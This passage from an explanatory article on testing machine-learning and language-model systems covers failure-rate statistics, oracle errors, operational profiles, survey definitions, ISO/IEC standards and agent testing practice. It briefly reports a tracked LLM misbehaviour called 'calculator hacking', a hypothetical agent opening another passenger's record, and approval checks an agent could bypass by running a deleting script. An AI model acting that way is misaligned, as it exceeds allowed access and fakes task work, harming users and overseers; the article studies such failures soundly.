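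Users may care more about a long run of tasks than about a single one. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. For k independent tasks, each with probability p of failure, this is (1 − p)ᵏ. With a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a user has only a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure.

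### How many tests without a failure?

Suppose the bank wants to show that its system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 inputs. If the true rate were p, the system would pass n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a system with an unacceptable rate must have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001 this gives 2,995 tests. A handy approximation is 3/p. If one test fails, the bank needs more tests to support the same claim, because a bad system is more likely to produce one failure or none than to produce none:

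| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 |

The bank must decide in advance how many failures to allow, as with any test that can be extended. Suppose it plans 2,995 tests and extends them to 4,742 only if it sees one failure. A system that fails on one in 1,000 inputs then has a 7.6 per cent chance of passing, instead of 5 per cent.

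The shortest test also rejects many good systems. A system that fails on 1 in 2,000 inputs comfortably meets the bank's requirement, yet it has only a 22 per cent chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. Wiesbrock gives a formula for limiting the risks of both rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. To have a 95 per cent chance of accepting this system and a 95 per cent chance of rejecting one that fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs, the bank would need about 31,500 tests and would have to allow some failures.

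These numbers hold only if the oracle is perfect. If it gave the wrong verdict on 3 per cent of correct and incorrect outputs alike, a flawless system would appear to fail about 90 of 2,995 tests, and would practically never pass. The bank could correct the total for these errors, as with wrong labels in a test set, but a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise the reported rate only from 3 per cent to 3.094 per cent. Ruling out that increase would typically take about 89,000 tests, even if the system were flawless and the bank knew the oracle's error rate exactly. If the bank misjudged the oracle's error rate by 0.1 percentage points, the mistake would be about as large as the failure rate it wanted to measure.

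Having experts recheck only the 90 or so reported failures takes much less work. This removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the oracle missed. If the oracle misses a random 3 per cent of failures, the bank needs only 92 more tests (3,087 instead of 2,995). But if the oracle tends to make the same mistakes as the model, it could miss most of the failures, and running more tests with the same oracle would not help.

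### Looking for failures and correcting for it

When testers sample inputs at random, most of their labelling effort goes to inputs that the model handles correctly. They can instead choose likely failures more often and give each one less weight in the estimate of the model's performance.

Suppose the bank has 10,000 unlabelled digits, of which its reader misreads 100. The reader is unsure about 1,000 of the digits, and 90 of the misreadings are among these. The other 10 are among the 9,000 digits that it reads confidently. A random sample of 200 would contain about two misreadings, and the estimated error rate would have a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. If the bank labels 100 digits from each group, it will find about nine misreadings. It then weights each group by its size:

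0.1 × (error rate among unsure digits) + 0.9 × (error rate among confident digits)

The bank finds more errors and also gets a more precise estimate, with the standard error falling to 0.41 points. But a single misreading can change the estimate sharply. If the sample contains nine misreadings among the unsure digits and none among the others, the estimate is 0.9 per cent. One misreading among the others would double it to 1.8 per cent, and the sample has about a 10 per cent chance of including one.

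Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, tested a more elaborate method called DeepEST. It chooses tests one at a time, usually favouring inputs that look suspicious but sometimes choosing at random, and then corrects the estimate for the unequal chances. One version uses the model's confidence to decide what looks suspicious, and another combines confidence with surprise. The researchers ran each version 30 times on five image classifiers, with 200 tests per run. In the table, a precision above 1 means that the method's average squared error was smaller than that of random sampling:

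| Classifier's accuracy | Failures found: random | Failures found: confidence | Failures found: combined | Precision: confidence | Precision: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.1% | 1.9 | 44.6 | 11.9 | 0.8 | 7.9 |
| 98.7% | 2.8 | 65.1 | 24.1 | 0.6 | 16.8 |
| 93.6% | 12.6 | 85.0 | 24.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 80.7% | 37.9 | 106.1 | 70.8 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 70.5% | 57.3 | 131.2 | 108.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The version that found the most failures gave worse estimates than random sampling for all five classifiers. The combined version gave better estimates for three of them and still found about two to nine times as many failures as random sampling. Of 30 small random samples used to test the most accurate classifier, 18 contained no failures and so gave an accuracy estimate of 100 per cent. However, 50 tests without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 6 per cent.

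*DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) later compared eight sampling methods. This time, DeepEST was one of the two with the worst estimates. The other was sometimes far off when its sample included an error the model had made with high confidence, as in the bank's example. A simpler method, which selects inputs with probability proportional to the model's lack of confidence, found about 70 failures in 200 tests of digit classifiers, compared with 15 for random sampling, and its estimates were about as good as random sampling's. On the hardest dataset, where failures were common, random sampling gave some of the best estimates.

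These methods estimate the failure rate on a large collection of unlabelled inputs. In both studies, the collection came from the same public dataset as the training pictures. The results therefore show how testers who already have inputs from actual use can label fewer of them, but not how to find such inputs.

### A model of the operating conditions

Because no recordings cover everything a new train will meet, Wiesbrock proposes building the profile from knowledge of the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. Experts first write an *ontology*, a structured description of the objects that can occur, their properties and their relations. For an automatic train, these objects include types of track, signals, weather and people. The ontology divides all possible situations into classes, and the experts give each class a probability. For example,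 if three of every seven pets are dogs and a third of dogs are black, the class "black dog" has a probability of 3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7.

With many properties, there are too many combinations to assign each a probability by hand. Wiesbrock's method needs only the overall probability of each property and a simple function for each dependency, such as lower temperatures in winter. An algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. Testers then draw classes at random, choose exact values (a "fast" train might travel at 87 kilometres per hour) and produce the scene in a simulator. They can also sort existing tests into the classes and reweight the results.

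The method assumes that

- the ontology includes everything that affects whether the system fails
- the probabilities and dependencies match actual use
- the system is equally likely to fail on any two situations in the same class
- the simulated scenes affect the system as real ones would.

Wiesbrock calls the third assumption the uniformity hypothesis and concedes that testers can hardly ever refine the classes far enough to satisfy it. For example, the bank's ontology might put all sevens in one class even though the reader handles plain and barred sevens very differently. A reader that fails on every barred seven would then score well if the simulator never draws the bar.

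Wiesbrock argues that any approximation of actual use is better than none, and cites experiments in which even rough models gave better results than choosing combinations of properties systematically. This is a reasonable argument for choosing tests by a rough profile, but a weaker one for bounds such as 1 in 1,000, because the calculation gives an equally exact figure whether the profile is right or wrong. A rudimentary version of the method has produced tests for a railway project, but the method has not yet been tried in detail on an AI system or compared with conventional methods.

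### What if the profile is wrong?

Testers can put an upper limit on the failure rate in use if they know roughly how wrong the profile might be. If no kind of input is more than three times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate in use is at most three times the rate in the tests, because no term in the sum for p more than triples. This guarantee doesn't hold if the tests leave out any kind of input that occurs in use. Zhao points out that reweighting can't replace missing observations.

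For a language model that already has users, developers can take the profile from recorded conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million conversations. They removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write another, and used a grader to estimate how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur. After release they measured the rates in real use, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of them.

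The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses web search superficially, as if it were a calculator. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real service, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from a change in the profile. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The study found no evidence that its forecasts were better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same, although they did better for most of the rates that changed by half or more.

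Outsiders have no access to such records. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. The predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviour related to agents' work, which those old chats seldom involved, than for other kinds. In both studies, the same grader measured the predicted and actual rates, so a mistake it made in both measurements would not show up as a forecasting error.

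### Dependent tests, rare harms and changing users

The bounds also assume that tests are independent. Suppose the bank's 2,995 digits come from 100 customers, about 30 from each, and the system reads either all of a customer's digits correctly or none of them. The bank then has only 100 independent observations. With no failures, it can be 95 per cent confident only that the system fails for fewer than about 3 per cent of customers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to language models that start each task in a new session, because an agent's earlier actions can affect its later ones.

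An average failure rate can also hide serious harm to a small group. Wiesbrock imagines a train that may fail to detect a person on the track in at most 1 in 100 million cases. It fails to detect people with light skin in 1 in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin in 2 in 100 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, but the rate for people with dark skin is twice the limit. Testers should therefore check each group separately, but at these rates that would take about 300 million failure-free tests per group, which is hardly feasible outside a simulator.

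Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. They measure the probability that each test question produces a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. They then take the ten highest probabilities and extrapolate to the highest one likely to occur among many more questions. If q is the level that one question in n exceeds, the forecast assumes that

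ln(1/n) = a × [−ln(−ln q)] + b

for constants a and b that they fit to those ten values. With 900 questions, 86 per cent of their forecasts for 90,000 questions were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for rare dangers but much less precise than a measured failure rate, and it assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as those in use.

That assumption can fail because people adapt to the system. Zhao points out that attackers choose their inputs in response to a system's defences, so a profile measured earlier may not predict their success. Ordinary users also adapt, for example by giving an agent harder tasks once they trust it. Replaying old conversations cannot fully capture these changes, because the users' messages were replies to an earlier model. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns.

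### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Many test sets are instead meant to find failures so that developers can fix them. Zhao compares this kind of testing to a driving lesson, in which the instructor repeats the hardest manoeuvres, and representative testing to the driving exam.

| | Tests chosen to cause failures | Tests drawn from the profile |
|---|---|---|
| A test fails | The failure is possible, and developers have an example to study | The same, and the failure counts towards an estimated rate |
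| No test fails | This search found nothing | The rate is probably below about 3/n |
| Typical weakness | Nobody knows how often such inputs occur | Rare failures are missing |

Suppose one digit reader misreads thousands of artificially altered digits, but such digits would make up only one in a million of those customers submit. A second reader reads all of the altered digits correctly but misreads 80 per cent of barred sevens, which make up 0.5 per cent of the bank's digits. The second reader does better on failure-finding tests, but in use it misreads 4 digits in 1,000 because of the bars alone. A representative set of 2,995 digits would therefore reveal about 12 of these errors, and probably none of the first reader's errors on altered digits. The bank may still be right to prefer the second reader if fraudsters can submit altered pictures.

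In ordinary software, too, the number of faults can be a poor guide to the rate of failure. Zhao cites a 1984 study of nine large IBM products by E. N. Adams, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, therefore want searches for adversarial inputs to concentrate on those likely to occur.

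Williams and colleagues compared the two kinds of test. OpenAI keeps sets of real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. For categories of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between models, testing on these prompts predicted the direction of the change only 54 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Replaying a representative sample of conversations predicted it 92 per cent of the time for the same categories. One possible reason is that a new model can improve on the prompts that made its predecessor misbehave while failing on others that nobody had collected.

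Developers can also accidentally turn a representative set into a failure-finding one. If the bank retrains its reader on the 12 misread sevens, it has to sample new digits before it can make a new claim about the failure rate.

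## What do surveys, standards and practitioners agree on?

Research surveys, international standards and practitioners largely agree on what a test oracle is and why machine-learning systems often lack one. But they describe failures differently, and none offers an accepted rule for when testing is sufficient.

### Three surveys of the research

*Machine Learning Testing*, by Zhang, Harman and colleagues, and *Testing machine learning based systems*, by Riccio, Jahangirova and colleagues (2020), both survey the field broadly. A more recent review by Guo and colleagues (2025) is narrower.

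| Survey | Scope | Studies | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machine Learning Testing* | All properties of learned systems, including privacy and efficiency | 144, up to June 2019 | Sorted studies by property, by part of the system and by step in the testing process |
| Riccio and colleagues | Whether systems perform their functions correctly | 70, up to February 2019 | Asked 33 set questions and identified 11 problems that the studies address |
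| Guo and colleagues | Coverage-guided testing of deep-learning models | 89, from October 2017 to April 2025 | Used 44 papers found by hand to choose search terms, then searched seven databases and followed citations |

The two broad surveys treat the oracle problem as central. Zhang and colleagues observe that much of the research tries to solve it, and Riccio and colleagues name creating oracles as one of the two most active areas. However, both surveys cover almost the same years and probably share many papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews.

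The number of papers on a topic also shows only how much it interests researchers. About 120 of the 144 papers surveyed in *Machine Learning Testing* test supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Only one tests reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (Giray, 2020) reviewed 141 studies and found that testing was by far the most popular topic, but engineers had only prototypes and proposals "with weak experimental proof".

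### One misreading, three descriptions

Suppose the bank's training pictures contain no barred sevens. The digit reader reads a customer's barred seven as a 4 with high confidence, and the system puts the wrong amount on the account without asking the clerk. The three surveys would describe this incident differently.

*Machine Learning Testing* defines machine-learning testing as "any activity designed to reveal machine learning bugs", and a bug as "any imperfection in a machine learning item that causes a discordance" between existing and required conditions. The item can be the data, the training program or the software library it uses, so the lack of barred sevens is a bug in the data. But Zhang and colleagues also use "bug" for the difference between existing and required behaviour, which would make the misreading a bug too, so the word covers both the fault and the failure.

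Riccio and colleagues distinguish the two, using an older glossary from the engineering association IEEE that says a system or component fails if it cannot perform its required functions within specified performance requirements. Since some wrong predictions are unavoidable, they expect the system around the model to recognise uncertainty and prevent harm. If it can't, it has a *data-sensitive fault*, one that causes a failure only for particular patterns of data. In their view, the fault is in the system because it used the reading without checking it.

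Guo and colleagues look only at the model. They define an *inference error* as a deviation from the expected output for a given input, under the task's specifications and operating conditions.

If the clerk had corrected the amount, the misreading would still be an inference error and the training data would still have a bug, but the system would not have failed. A supplier and a buyer who each counted "errors" could therefore report different numbers for the same week of cheques. All three definitions also assume that someone has established what the system must do, which Kästner argues is usually not the case for learned models.

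### What has changed since the surveys

Researchers have since made progress on some of the gaps and open problems in these surveys:

| Gap or open problem | Where it appears | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Models that don't learn from labelled examples | *Machine Learning Testing* | Many studies now test language models and agents |
| Correctness when repeated training gives different models | Riccio and colleagues | Statistical tests now compare groups of retrained models |
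| Realistic test inputs | Riccio and colleagues | Diffusion models produce more valid pictures, but can still remove a pedestrian |
| Reliable measures and benchmarks for comparing methods | Riccio and colleagues | Kao and colleagues have put many adequacy measures into one tool, but studies still define faults differently |
| Whether structural coverage serves the goals of testing | Guo and colleagues | Experiments on language models found only a weak link with errors |

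The second problem seems to have seen the most progress, perhaps because statisticians already had suitable methods. The last has seen the least, even though coverage-guided testing depends on solving it. Guo and colleagues explain that this kind of testing assumes testers are more likely to find errors when they explore more of a model's behaviour.

### When is an agent's behaviour correct?

None of the three surveys focuses on agents. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that an agent's correctness is often "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that no single expected output defines it.

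This phrase covers two different situations. In the first, many outputs are acceptable, and which is best may depend on whether the user is, say, a product manager or a technical lead. A good grader can still judge each output separately. In the second, the requirement applies to many runs together. An airline might require its agent to change bookings correctly 95 per cent of the time. Each run is right or wrong, but only a series of runs can show whether the agent meets the requirement. Some requirements have no meaning for a single run, such as a rule that the agent must offer compensation equally often to customers with similar complaints.

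Huo and colleagues also want testers to examine an agent's *trajectory*, the recorded sequence of its reasoning, tool use and observations. An agent might change the right booking but open another passenger's record on the way. The trajectory would show this problem, which a check of the final database would miss.

However, testing trajectories can cause new false alarms. If the agent may check the fare and the seat in either order, a test that requires one order will fail good runs that use the other, much as some hidden tests fail a working repair because of a function's name. Huo and colleagues list the definition of an acceptable trajectory as an open problem. Commercial tools already record trajectories, but developers who inspect them while debugging rarely turn those checks into automatic tests.

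Even when everyone agrees that an agent has failed, they may not know which step caused the failure. In a trajectory of 50 to 200 steps, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. According to Huo and colleagues, even the best models are only modestly accurate at finding the faulty step.

### What the standards define

ISO and IEC, which jointly set international standards for information technology, have published two general documents on testing AI. *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) is a Technical Report, which provides information and sets no requirements. ISO/IEC closed a review of it in March 2026 and still lists it as published.

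ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems* (2025) is a Technical Specification, which contains requirements. It explains how to apply the existing ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 software-testing standards to AI. It is Part 2 of a new series, ISO/IEC 42119. In *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026), the certification company SGS called it the series' first milestone. Other parts cover *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and generative models that answer text prompts with text. The AI Standards Hub's catalogue lists Part 3, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems*, as a draft.

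The 2020 guidelines define a test oracle as a "source of information for determining whether a test has passed or failed", which is close to how researchers use the term. The source is often a specification, but it can also be a similar program or a human expert. The guidelines describe the oracle problem as the main challenge in testing AI.

The guidelines don't define failure, although they use the word to define an oracle's two errors. In their terms, a *false negative* is a reported failure that is really a pass, and a *false positive* is a reported pass that is really a failure. Software testers commonly use these terms the other way round, with a false positive meaning a false alarm. Suppose a supplier reports a false positive rate of 2 per cent for its grader, and 100 of 10,000 outputs are unacceptable. In the common usage, the grader will raise about 198 false alarms. By the ISO/IEC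 definitions, it will miss about two unacceptable outputs.

The guidelines' terms for coverage also differ from those in research. In the guidelines, a neuron counts as activated if its output is above zero, and coverage measured with any other threshold is called *threshold coverage*. Researchers call both neuron coverage. The threshold greatly affects the score, so readers cannot interpret a score without knowing which definition the tester used.

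The definitions of sign-sign coverage also differ. Both require the chosen pair of neurons to change sign between two tests. The research version requires the other neurons in the first neuron's layer to keep their signs, while the ISO/IEC version requires this of the other neurons in the next layer. A pair of tests can therefore satisfy one definition and not the other.

### What developers test

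Developers' own accounts are mostly about change. You, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems*, interviewed 22 developers from different fields about testing systems that they keep updating. The developers' difficulties included:

- *regression faults*, where a new version gets wrong what the old one got right, like the retrained reader that began to misread ordinary 4s
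- differences between a model's results on stored data and its behaviour in live use
- collecting test data.

*Machine Learning Testing*, by Zhang and colleagues, recommends testing after release as well as before, because tests on stored data differ from live use. Test data often don't represent future inputs. Tests before release also can't reproduce problems such as lost data or delayed calls, and they don't provide business figures, such as how many users click on a recommendation.

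Other studies of industry describe similar concerns. *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024) concludes that engineers learn to balance velocity, visibility and versioning. For *Testing Machine Learning Systems in Industry*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2022) collected 87 survey responses and interviewed seven senior practitioners, because industrial teams still faced new testing problems despite all the research.

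Several obstacles probably limit the use of research tools in such work. When Giray reviewed them, most were prototypes. Guo and colleagues still listed practical deployment and tool support as open challenges in 2025. Some methods, such as making mutants by retraining, also require a lot of computation.

The tools may also solve a different problem from the one developers have. A coverage score for the bank's stored pictures can't provide pictures from its new scanner or show that the live system crops them differently. Once someone has collected new pictures, the score could still help the bank choose which ones to label.

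For agents, most of the evidence comes from public code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined the documentation, code, settings and tests of 157 open-source projects. Developers mainly checked basic functions and restricted high-risk actions, but their protections did not consistently limit the model's influence across all the ways an agent could act. For example, a project might require approval before an agent deletes a file directly, but not before it runs a script that deletes the file.

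Developers also seem to test the software around the model more than the instructions they give it. An early version of *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications, and found that only about 1 per cent of the tests involved prompts. *Tangent* (2026), which Huo and colleagues cite and Pan also co-wrote, found that 7 to 8 per cent of tests in open-source agent projects covered security, speed, resilience and similar requirements.

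These percentages don't measure effort, because one test of a prompt may run hundreds of conversations while one test of a tool may check a single number. Public code also leaves out checks that people make by hand, and companies with private products may test more thoroughly. Still, the figures suggest that an agent project can have a large test suite that rarely exercises the part that makes the decisions.

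### Who decides when to stop?

According to Guo and colleagues, a coverage-guided search usually ends when coverage reaches a preset level or the computing budget runs out. Reaching the preset level would be informative if coverage reliably tracked errors. Running out of budget shows only how much computing the tester had available.

Teams that build agents use their own judgement. Huo and colleagues report, again from *Tangent*, that some teams cover unusual cases or base tests on their knowledge of the field. Others inspect a sample of trajectories, group similar user requests, or set a tolerable failure rate. Each approach can be sensible for one project, but they provide no common scale for comparing test suites.

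Huo and colleagues want formal measures based on an agent's behaviour, such as which tools it chooses, how it uses its memory and how it changes its surroundings. Such measures could have the same problem as neuron coverage. An agent that chooses among five tools at each of ten steps has almost ten million (5¹⁰) possible sequences, so nearly every new run would raise a score that counted sequences. There are only 25 possible pairs of consecutive tools, so a few dozen ordinary runs might cover them all. An agent that fails on a sequence one time in ten would also usually pass a test that covers it only once. Researchers would still have to show that test suites with higher scores find more failures.

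The article's checklist for organisations includes measuring and reporting the adequacy of their testing, using figures such as the variety of trajectories and the share of known failure types that the tests cover. But according to the article, no accepted standard exists, so an organisation can report these figures without knowing whether they are high enough. Another item, setting acceptance criteria for many runs together, is easier to act on because a team can check those criteria with the statistical methods for pass rates.

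The standards don't settle the matter either. The 2020 guidelines describe six coverage measures for neural networks but, as a Technical Report, cannot require any of them. *ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 on testing AI/ML software*, from the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device makers, criticises the guidelines for listing such measures without explaining whether they are valid.

The 2025 specification also has a section on specialist coverage measures, but its general approach is to choose tests according to risk. It includes requirements from the standards on test processes and test documentation, but not from the one on test design techniques. ISO/IEC therefore seems to regulate how teams plan and record their testing more than how much they must do. Two banks could assess their risks through the same process, and one could decide to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 while the other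 chose 1 in 10,000 and needed about 100 times as many tests.
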